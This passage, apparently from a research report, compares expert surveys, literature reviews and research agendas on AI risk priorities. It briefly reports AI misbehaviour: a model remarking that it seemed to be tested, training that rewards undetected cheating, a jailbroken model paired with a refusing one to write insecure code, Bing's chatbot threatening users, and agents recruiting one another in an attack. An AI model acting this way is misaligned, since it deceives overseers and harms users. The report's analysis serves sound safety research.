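The views of those who did not reply could change the result considerably. If only a quarter of them would have given a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%, not 51%. Nobody knows whether they are less worried. People who fear AI may be keener to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its method is because of misunderstandings.

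The survey probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. That could matter because their views seem to differ from those of university researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers doubted more than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth.

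Small changes of wording can affect forecasts even among the same kind of respondent. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. AI Impacts does not know what explains the 56-year gap. Researchers' views about extinction may not be very stable either.

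#### What researchers want to prioritise

Researchers were most concerned about harms that have already begun. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% had that level of concern about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control of populations, and about inequality. Fewer than half (46%) had it about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

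This is weaker support for putting present harms first than it appears, because "concern" combines how likely something is with how bad it would be. A researcher might regard more misinformation as nearly certain, put extinction at 10%, and call the first more concerning, while still believing that extinction would kill far more people on average. The thirty-year limit also leaves out later catastrophes. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question, but the other 97% could easily include people who give extinction a 10% chance.

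Researchers agree more about safety research in general. In the December 2024 survey, 72% wanted more of it, compared with AI Impacts' figure of 70% for 2023. But a researcher who wants fairer hiring software and one who wants to stop an AI takeover could both give that answer, so it doesn't show which kinds of safety research they would prioritise. Researchers were almost evenly split on the pace of AI development, however, with 34% preferring it faster, 34% slower and 29% about the same.

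*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful for comparing risks, because 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk by the same standard. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and can then revise their own. For 18 of the 24 risks, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. Even assuming governments and companies took practical steps against the risks, they still put the chance above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

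That list includes both present harms and future catastrophes, which gives some support to the spectrum view. But the threshold for a catastrophe was something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The estimates are also surprisingly high when taken together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts need not believe the combined chance is that high, but people who judge risks one at a time may not notice what their answers imply together.

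In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The sample is too small to show that opinion has shifted since 2024.

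#### Dividing up the risk

In 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked researchers how existential risk from AI divides among several scenarios, including war and competition. Such a breakdown is more useful for choosing between projects than a single figure for the total risk, because it indicates the most risk each project could remove. For example, if the total risk is 10% and a quarter of it comes from war, preventing all war between AI-armed states would remove 2.5 percentage points. Even a perfect method of aligning a single system might not reduce that part of the risk at all.

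Respondents also disagree about what a catastrophe would look like. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert complained that people wrongly expect catastrophe to come from a rogue AI instead of from slow, accumulating structural harms. Kasirzadeh makes a similar argument about accumulating harms. Another expert thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". People worried about such different dangers could give the same probability of catastrophe but want different research.

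All these probabilities are judgements about something that has never happened. The Forecasting Research Institute collects specific predictions about AI from experts, practised forecasters and the public, then measures how accurate they were, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek. It has also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. A good record on ordinary questions is a reason to take someone's other forecasts more seriously, but a person who accurately predicts next year's AI test scores may be no better than others at judging the risk of extinction.

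### The missing estimates for s-risk

None of these surveys includes a separate question about s-risk, and no other published survey of researchers or the public appears to either. The existing answers also can't be used to estimate how likely respondents think s-risks are. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, described in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023), researchers divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%. A researcher who feared a galaxy full of suffering minds would have had to put that future in the same category as human extinction. She might also have counted a mostly happy future as good even if it contained an s-risk.

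The only remaining estimates of the probability of s-risks are conflicting guesses by the few who have written about them, such as Sotala and Gloor, and 80,000 Hours. A tenfold difference in that probability can decide whether s-risk work should come first, as the worked comparison of two projects showed.

Without a survey, it is also unclear why most AI safety researchers don't work on s-risks. They may think s-risks are very unlikely, give suffering less weight than s-risk researchers do, or believe that nothing they could do would help. More evidence about how AI systems behave might persuade the first group but would matter little to the second, and the third would need to see a remedy that works.

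A survey could separate these reasons by asking about probability, moral weight and tractability separately. It would need at least two questions about probability, one on whether suffering will ever vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far, and one on whether the future will be worse than extinction. It would also have to handle very small probabilities, because people who round their estimates of extinction to 5% or 10% may not be able to tell 0.1% from 0.01%. They might find it easier to say how many times more likely they think extinction is than an s-risk.

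## Reviews of what AI safety research covers

The topics researchers publish on can differ from the risks they say worry them in surveys, and counts of published work depend heavily on which papers the reviewers looked for.

### The published field up to 2023

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh examined whether published AI safety research matches the common picture of a field devoted to preventing extinction. They searched two large academic databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI, such as "machine learning", with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Each paper also had to contain a word related to a stage of an AI system's life, but these included common words such as "model" and "data". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. Tracing citations from 11 influential papers added 117 more.

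They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven. The table lists the eight types of risk they found, from most to least common.

| Type of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data lead to mistakes |
| Lack of monitoring | People cannot see how a system reaches its decisions |
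| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | A system tries harmful actions while it is learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters the data to fool the system |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system resists correction or tampers with its own reward |

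The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the smallest group. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) says that papers on extinction are "a very small fraction" of the total, and that about two thirds of all the papers propose or test a specific remedy. She and Gyevnar see AI safety as a continuation of older safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

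### What the count can support

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object that equating AI safety with existential risk misleads the public, drives researchers away and makes doubters resist safety measures. The count supports only the first objection, by showing that published AI safety research covers more than extinction. It does not test the other two. Testing the second would require asking people who left the field or never joined it.

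The search terms also affected the result. Statisticians call methods that cope with bad data "robust", so searching for that word will turn up many papers on noise and outliers. Requiring a safety motive removed some of them, but a paper on blurred images can easily mention safety in its introduction. By contrast, a lot of work on existential risk appears in preprints, company reports and online forums, most of which the review left out, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Existential risk's true share of safety research is therefore probably larger than their sample suggests, but these data don't show by how much.

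The search was also a poor way to find work on present harms because it left out words such as "fairness", "bias" and "discrimination". It would have found a study of a racist hiring program only if the study used one of the three safety words. The review is therefore better evidence of variety within engineering than of work on every harm that the spectrum view covers. It is also nearly three years out of date, so it misses most of the experiments on groups of language models.

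Sorting papers by subject is also limited because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, two papers could report similar experiments while only one mentions future systems. A method for detecting when a model's answer is uncertain might help a hospital now and help people supervise a far more capable system later, whether or not its inventors wrote about extinction.

Even a perfect count of papers would not show how to divide up research effort. If 5% of papers concerned a danger that accounts for half the expected harm, that would be a reason to work on it more, unless the existing papers showed that nothing helps. Kasirzadeh cites the "very small fraction" to show that the field covers much else, but someone worried about extinction can cite the same figure as proof that the problem is neglected. To decide where more work should go, they would need to know how much harm an extra paper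 on each subject would prevent, which the review did not measure.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that fixes for today's systems will not work on a superintelligence. She replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that aircraft inspections became strict over decades as people learned from failures. Investigators can study a crashed plane and change the next one, but nobody could do that after an extinction. People can still learn something about larger failures from smaller ones, as they did about tools that agents share from the attack on Hugging Face. But learning from failures is a much less reassuring approach for a system that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

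### How to define AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They want one that explains why the field's central projects belong together and that helps reduce harm from AI. They compare their own Safety Conception with the Catastrophic Conception and the Engineering Conception. The Engineering Conception limits the field to work that uses safety engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

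They think the Catastrophic Conception explains the field badly because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. When a language model produces hate speech or instructions for making bombs, both come from the text it learned from, so a definition that covered only the instructions would split one problem in two. The Engineering Conception leaves out other things, including proposals to license the most powerful models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

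Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly disagree with Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh on this point, although all four want a broader field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call for more research on social and political questions and do not say that only engineering counts. But a funder who took their comparison with aviation literally might reject the theoretical work that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to keep.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how the definitions affect harm by imagining three research communities, each using a different definition to choose projects and advise governments. The community that follows the Safety Conception picks whatever prevents the most harm. The other two rule out some projects in advance, so they will probably prevent less harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that the Catastrophic Conception could let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

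This argument assumes that the first community can tell which projects prevent the most harm. Real funders often can't, and they may favour results they can measure. Fixing a hiring program can show results within months, while research on deception by future systems may show none for years. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work is much easier to assess when the systems already exist. Work on the gravest risks could therefore get too little funding because its progress is hard to see, even if its expected benefit is larger. A community that reserved part of its budget for preventing catastrophes might then prevent more harm, despite its narrower rule.

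A broad label can also hide this kind of neglect. Suppose spending on AI safety rises from $100 million to $200 million a year, while the part spent on preventing catastrophes falls from $40 million to $20 million. A minister who sees only the totals will think that the worst dangers are getting more attention.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that catastrophes would still come first wherever they deserved to. This is fair in principle, but it does not help a funder who cannot judge what deserves priority. Publishing the figures separately for each kind of risk would solve the minister's problem without narrowing the definition.

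Even someone who puts extinction first could easily accept some of their practical advice. They want conferences to present research on social and catastrophic harms together, and funders to consider proposals that never mention catastrophe. They also say that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Merging teams is riskier than sharing a conference, because a single team with one budget may drop whichever work is slower to produce results.

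### Whose terms?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini count Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?", among the proposals to broaden the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it when they call for more study of "sociotechnical" safety, which considers the people and institutions around an AI system as well as the system itself.

The Safety Conception only partly answers Lazar and Nelson's question. It includes more kinds of harm in the field, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that AI safety researchers usually assume that a given outcome is harmful and measurable. Research that challenges those assumptions often falls outside Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition.

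Suppose a city wants software that predicts which residents will commit benefit fraud. A safety researcher can count how many innocent people it flags and try to lower the number. Some residents may object to being scored at all, however accurate the scores are. Whether they should be able to stop the scoring is a question about legitimate power, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave such questions to other fields. So even if a definition of AI safety covers every harm researchers list, residents may still have no say in which harms are listed.

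### The AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI, and sorted them into seven broad domains and 24 narrower categories. The average document covered only eight of the 24 categories, so a company that used one of them to check a product could easily miss an important risk.

Multi-agent risks appeared in 7% of the documents, or about five of them. The category is also new. The MIT AI Risk Repository had 23 categories at the time of its *Repository Updates* (2024) and 24, including multi-agent risks, by its *Repository Update* (2025). The team describes the new category in terms of conflict, collusion, selection pressures and lack of trust, much as Hammond and colleagues did in their 2025 report.

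Slattery and colleagues looked for general lists of AI risks and excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so a subject could have a large specialist literature and still get a low percentage. The 7% therefore doesn't measure how much of all research concerns multi-agent risk. It shows that people who list the dangers of AI usually forget this one or think it too minor to include.

Experts' ratings don't settle which risks should set AI safety's research priorities. The *Expert Survey* (2025) calculated the promise of research areas by multiplying importance by tractability, and research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly. But multi-agent risk was not among the five most severe risks in the Delphi study of 272 experts, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists as dangerous capabilities, competition between developers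 or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The two results may be compatible, because interactions between agents could make cyberattacks or competition worse without the experts counting that harm as multi-agent risk.

None of the 24 categories is for s-risk. The closest is the welfare and rights of AI systems, which appeared in only two documents. It could include the suffering of digital minds, but not of wild animals on other planets or people tortured by a dictator. Extinction has no category either, because the team classified risks by the kind of danger, not its size. Extinction could come under weapons, for example, or AI systems that pursue their own goals.

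The missing category matters more for s-risk than for extinction, because AI Impacts asks researchers about extinction directly. The Delphi experts rated the repository's 24 categories, so they could not rate s-risk separately. If survey designers take their questions from existing lists, they will not collect estimates for a risk the lists omit, and people may then take the lack of estimates as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

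Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a risk that appears in 60 documents is not necessarily worse than one that appears in five. It may just be more familiar, particularly if authors borrow from earlier lists.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom in the two fields. Researchers on present harms and future catastrophes might be expected to collaborate if their work shares causes and methods. The study used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. The near-equal split between safety and ethics partly reflects the choice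 of conferences, which included two that specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI.

They then examined the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, and report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same side. The figure would have been about 50% if the purely safety and purely ethics authors had paired up at random.

But 51% of the 4,564 more active authors were mixed, meaning they had written on both safety and ethics, and the 83.1% figure for collaborations within a group appears to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own group. On those figures, for every 100 collaborations between the two groups, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 out of 591, or 83.1%, without counting any mixed authors. The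 figure therefore describes only about half of the more active researchers. The mixed label is broad, though, since an author with a dozen safety papers could count as mixed because of a single ethics keyword.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the two sides is fragile. They found that the 1% of authors with the most collaborators were on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific authors who would connect almost any two groups in the network. Chains of up to five steps linked only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. This real but moderate gap is better evidence of separation.

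Co-authorship also doesn't measure what people read. A fairness researcher could use a safety researcher's method for inspecting models without the two ever meeting.

Roytburg and Miller think the divide has spread to policy. They criticise the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a review by a large international group of experts, for focusing on technical control and existential risk while largely neglecting bias and fairness. This criticism is overstated, since the report has a section on bias as well as one on loss of control. They find the opposite gap in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which does not cover long-term catastrophes.

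None of this shows that separation does harm. Two groups with different problems may sensibly work apart, and the case for bringing them together depends on whether they would achieve more. To find out, Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, that auditors could look for bias using safety researchers' tools for examining a model's internal workings, and that a shared test could require a model to resist manipulation and treat different groups fairly at the same time. If joint teams found faults that separate teams had missed, funders would have a practical reason to support joint work, whichever risks they put first.

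## The research programmes each view has produced

Research agendas describe what researchers would do with more time and money, beyond the work they have already finished and published. The agendas for the four views overlap a good deal, but some recommend work that people with other priorities consider useless or even harmful.

### Delegation to AI systems

Critch and Krueger wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* for AI researchers who already took extinction seriously and wanted technical problems to work on. They left out the other futures that Bostrom counts as existential catastrophes, because extinction is easier to define and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad.

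"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" sorts its 29 research directions by the number of people or organisations delegating tasks and the number of AI systems they delegate to. The examples in the table are invented.

| Who delegates | To whom | Example | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person or organisation | One AI system | A doctor asks a program to read a scan | 12 |
| One person or organisation | Several AI systems | A company runs a fleet of delivery robots | 8 |
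| Several people or organisations | One AI system | Five countries share a system that manages a river | 5 |
| Several people or organisations | Several AI systems | Rival companies' agents bargain with one another | 4 |

Most earlier technical work on catastrophic risk dealt with the first case. Critch and Krueger doubt that the world would stay that simple for long. If one company built a powerful system that did what it was asked, outsiders would want a share of control, competitors would copy the system, and the company could profit from selling copies.

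People might learn to manage all these systems without much technical preparation. Countries agreed to stop producing CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But in the First World War, military tactics lagged behind machine guns and poison gas, with terrible results. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know which precedent is the better guide, but they recommend preparing for the last case. They list the fewest research directions for it, though they expect research on the simpler cases to help.

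In each case, they ask whether people can understand the AI, tell it what to do, and regain control when that fails. They worry most about AI that would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that nobody could stop. Such AI would not have to outperform people at everything, just as a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. Machines can work on Mars, but people need particular temperatures, air and food, so most unstoppable changes on that scale would probably be fatal to people unless developers had worked hard to make the AI safe.

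Critch and Krueger discuss possible harmful side effects of every direction they propose. They write that if they had included only research with no such side effects, "the result would have been a very empty document".

### Critch's scores

ARCHES does not rank its directions. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives each of ten existing fields a score out of ten for how much it helps to prevent extinction or anything comparably bad. It also estimates how neglected each field was then and would be by 2030. Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective".

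| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: holding people and companies responsible for what their AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability: making a system's reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice: combining many people's wishes into one decision | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 4 | 3 |
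| Preventing side effects | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations: the theory of what agents are and how they decide | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training several agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning: teaching AI what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Although Critch worries about extinction, he rates fairness research far above teaching AI what people want, mainly for political reasons. Governments rarely require something that companies can plausibly call impossible. Once researchers have shown how to explain a system's decisions or reduce its bias, companies have less excuse to refuse, and regulating AI starts to look normal. Critch contrasts technology companies with drug companies, which need authorisation to develop viruses and must accept outside audits.

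He gives preference learning the lowest mark because he expects companies to use it mainly to sell products and advertisements. He also thinks progress in aligning single systems lets companies release powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties. This argument is strongest if companies would otherwise wait for better alignment. If competition would make them release their systems anyway, alignment research takes away little negotiating time and makes those systems safer.

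Critch similarly worries that multi-agent reinforcement learning could help companies deploy fleets of machines that interact too fast for people to follow. He sees the most promise in teaching separately trained agents to cooperate, but even that could help machines work together in ways that harm people.

The ranking also goes out of date quickly. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a crude guide to where an extra researcher would help most. By this measure, interpretability comes second in 2020, with 48 points to accountability's 56. On Critch's forecasts for 2030, it falls to joint fifth with 16, while accountability still leads with 40. Critch did not score tractability separately, so a funder would still need to estimate what an extra researcher could achieve.

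### A current agenda on loss of control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) covers seven policy areas, including the danger that people lose control of AI. Critch and Krueger had to reason mostly about hypothetical systems, but researchers can now respond to behaviour they have seen. For example, when Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned.

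Bengio and colleagues therefore want tests that work even when a model recognises them. They want researchers to keep models' written reasoning honest and readable, and to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. They also want outside authorities to know about powerful systems that a company uses only internally. Critch asked for something similar in 2020, when he complained that technology companies were "black boxes" to society.

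People who think survival is not enough propose different work. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about how to govern space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing any "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Most of this work is political, so a funder who looked only for computer science projects would miss it.

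### From conflict to personas

In January 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda by Jesse Clifton. The Center thought that threats against people who care about others' welfare might be among the largest sources of future suffering. Clifton asked, among other things, whether spreading power among many AI developers would make conflict more likely, how AI systems could make believable promises, and whether surrogate goals could make threats less harmful. He also proposed experimenting on current systems and studying how human supervisors would behave in a negotiation.

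Many of these questions also matter to people who put extinction first, since a war between AI-armed states could kill everyone. But someone who thinks s-risks are only slightly worse than extinction might still prefer ordinary alignment research. An AI that is indifferent to people seems more likely than one that tortures them to carry out a threat, and alignment research deals with indifference more directly.

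The Center on Long-Term Risk later began to measure traits such as spite in AI systems, then changed direction again. According to its *2025 Plans*, many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government institutes and the wider safety community. It therefore wanted to be known for leading one kind of research that these groups would value. It considered studying models' personas, their behaviour in long negotiations, and AI assistants that could help with strategy.

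The *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains why the Center on Long-Term Risk chose to study personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together. Nobody can study the future systems that might cause an s-risk, and no single route to disaster stands out, so researchers cannot easily start from a particular catastrophe and work backwards. The Center therefore wants results that would be useful in many scenarios. It also wants to influence how bad traits arise instead of only measuring them. Finally, it now worries about AI that might cause suffering outside a conflict, so its concerns include sadism and a desire to punish as well as spite.

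Another reason is that some bad behaviour is hard to remove directly. For instance, it is difficult to design training tasks on which cheating is impossible. Telling a model never to cheat may backfire if its training then rewards undetected cheating, because the model learns to disobey. Changing the character a model takes on might work better.

These are sensible reasons when so much is uncertain, but research that earns a good reputation will not always be what most reduces suffering. The Center's success has also made the subject less neglected. OpenAI, Anthropic and many others followed up the early work on emergent misalignment that the Center had helped produce, so another general study of personas now adds less than it once did. Spite may still get too little attention, because companies have a strong commercial reason to stop a chatbot insulting customers but much less reason to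 test whether it would accept a loss to hurt a rival's AI.

"Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results", a publication from the first half of 2026 listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), questions some of the evidence for a technique the Center had helped to develop. This is a good sign that the Center is willing to check its own work.

### Bargaining and the risk of backfiring

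The Center still studies conflict. Its research page describes the 2020 agenda as still influential, especially on its work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off. DiGiovanni (2026) warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that AI systems might not adopt such changes even though everyone would benefit, because the systems or the people supervising them might already have committed to incompatible rules. The Center is therefore drafting policies that AI companies could adopt before such commitments are made.

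The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that its own work could make matters worse. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) mentions research on when attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. The simulated battle described earlier had this kind of weakness, because it could lead one agent to hold out for more. Work on personas could also backfire if, for example, a cruel ruler used a method for removing sadism from a model to work out how to add it.

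The Center calls its research on these dangers "strategic readiness" and tries to work out when each measure would be safe to use. This caution is reasonable because a mistake about s-risks could be extremely harmful. But much of the research is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether the Center's tests for a safe measure are sound.

The Center is also small and has recently lost senior staff. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor, who became research director after he left, departed that August. The Center had hoped to hire three researchers during the year, and its review lists one new recruit. Its fundraising target for 2026 was $400,000, which would cover part of its budget. The money would help pay for one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher, a community coordinator and computing, while keeping a year's funding in reserve.

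### Testing agents together

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposed cooperation as a subject for AI research in its own right, with examples ranging from scheduling meetings to maintaining peace. Hammond and colleagues made more specific recommendations about evaluation, prevention and collaboration with other fields.

Evaluation comes first because developers mostly test their systems one at a time. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that shows what such tests can miss. The researchers combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Individual models succeeded in generating code with security holes less than 3% of the time. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, with Claude doing the difficult but innocent-looking parts and Llama doing the rest.

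To prevent such failures, Hammond and colleagues suggest secure ways for agents to communicate, tools for undoing what agents have done, and research on how agents could reward one another for cooperating. They also want help from people who already deal with similar problems. Stock exchanges, for instance, can halt trading automatically when prices move too sharply. Lawyers would have to work out who pays when two companies' agents each behave reasonably but together cause damage.

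Fairness can also become a multi-agent problem. Suppose a job applicant must pass three independent screening programs, and each is 10% less likely to accept people from a certain group. Members of that group are then about 27% less likely to pass all three, even though a regulator might accept the bias in any one of them. Hammond and colleagues note that systems designed to work together could sometimes cancel out one another's unfairness.

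The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (September 2026) set out five areas for action, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Foundation also published the report by Hammond and colleagues. The table's last column gives a rough judgement of how each proposal might have helped against the attack on Hugging Face.

| Area | Proposal | Possible effect on the attack |
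|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard IDs for agents and registers of models | Small, because the agents used login details they had found |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems | Might have revealed that agents would recruit one another |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Might have closed the message board within hours |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they grow | Might have brought in outside help after the trouble in June |
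| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing rules | Might have made OpenAI slower to restart the tests |

Monitoring looks the most useful in this case. An ID scheme would work better for ordinary business between agents, where each side wants to know who the other is. Before governments require any of these measures, someone should test whether they work on agents trying to evade them.

### The Singapore Consensus

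*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a research agenda for the spectrum view. It came out of a meeting in April 2025 attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries, including university researchers, AI company researchers and government representatives. It groups research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The research on assessing risks covers both loss of control and AI's effects on jobs, misinformation and privacy.

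The 2026 edition adds a fourth group, society's ability to cope when prevention fails, because misuse and accidents had increased. Its seven policy areas range from child safety and mental health to biological weapons, but none concerns s-risks. The edition covers only general-purpose AI, not narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so it probably also excludes the Dutch tax authority's risk profiles and the German petrol stations' pricing software.

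Bengio and colleagues also point out that more research is not always what is needed to reduce a harm. They describe the science of preventing AI-generated images of child abuse as comparatively mature, and say that progress now depends mainly on common standards and on getting companies to adopt safeguards. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A harm can therefore deserve urgent action from regulators without being the best use of a researcher's time. Research is still needed on testing models that recognise when they are being tested, because nobody yet has a reliable way to do it.

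Both editions emphasise work that competitors could share, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Participants commented on drafts, and both editions tried to keep what participants broadly agreed on. Agreement across companies and countries is useful evidence that many people find a project acceptable, but weaker evidence that the project matters most, because this kind of process tends to leave out the disputes that a funder has to settle. Neither edition says whether an extra $1 million should go to child safety or to loss of control.

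### Where the agendas agree

The next table compares how useful seven kinds of research look from each view. The ratings are this report's own judgements, based on the agendas and the arguments in earlier sections.

| Research area | Existential risk | Suffering risk | Multi-agent risk | Spectrum of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Priority | Useful, but might make threats more believable | Useful for trust between agents | Useful |
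| Alignment of single systems | Priority for many, but might speed up release | Mixed, because of near misses | Necessary but not enough | Useful |
| Multi-agent evaluation | Useful | Useful | Priority | Useful |
| Bargaining between agents | Mixed: might prevent wars or help machines exclude people | Priority, if it does not backfire | Priority, but might help collusion | Minor |
| Malicious dispositions | Useful, though an indifferent AI could also kill everyone | Priority | Useful, because spite causes conflict | Useful |
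| Fairness and accountability | Useful as a basis for regulation | Minor | Useful, because bias can add up | Priority |
| Incident reporting | Useful as a warning | Minor | Priority | Priority |

People with any of the four views have some reason to support multi-agent evaluation and incident reporting, and no obvious reason to oppose either. Incident reports help least with s-risks, but they could still record early signs of malice, such as the threats Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to its users.

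People who agree that a research area is valuable may still disagree about which projects within it matter. Critch and someone who studies discrimination both value fairness research, but Critch wants it to make regulation of powerful AI more feasible. A method that works only on mortgage applications could help thousands of people but do little to make such regulation feasible. Interpretability raises a similar problem, because it could make agents' threats believable as well as their promises.

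The sharpest conflicts concern alignment and bargaining. Someone worried about extinction might fund a project to give AI human values, while someone worried about s-risks might oppose it for fear of a near miss. Funders can reduce some of these conflicts by attaching conditions to grants, such as requiring cooperation researchers to test whether their agents collude against people.

### What each view has to spend

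Comparable budget figures for the four views do not seem to exist. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) found no public database of how many people work on each approach and how much time they give it, so it calls for one. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks, but nobody has counted the other groups in the same way.

Even a careful count of the research under each view would depend on where one draws the lines between them. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped to pay for the Center on Long-Term Risk's unpublished work on spite. That grant could be classed under multi-agent risk, s-risk or both, but including the full amount under both would count the money twice. Company research is even harder to classify, because the same work may serve both present and future safety.

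Without such figures, a claim that one view is neglected depends largely on impressions. The Center's $400,000 target shows that a modest donation could make a noticeable difference there, but not that it would do more good than the same amount spent on incident reporting.

### Would a portfolio settle the dispute?

Since all four views have some support, a funder could pay for work on each. This makes sense if the first few projects in an area achieve more than later ones. But the funder would still need a way to decide how much each area should get.

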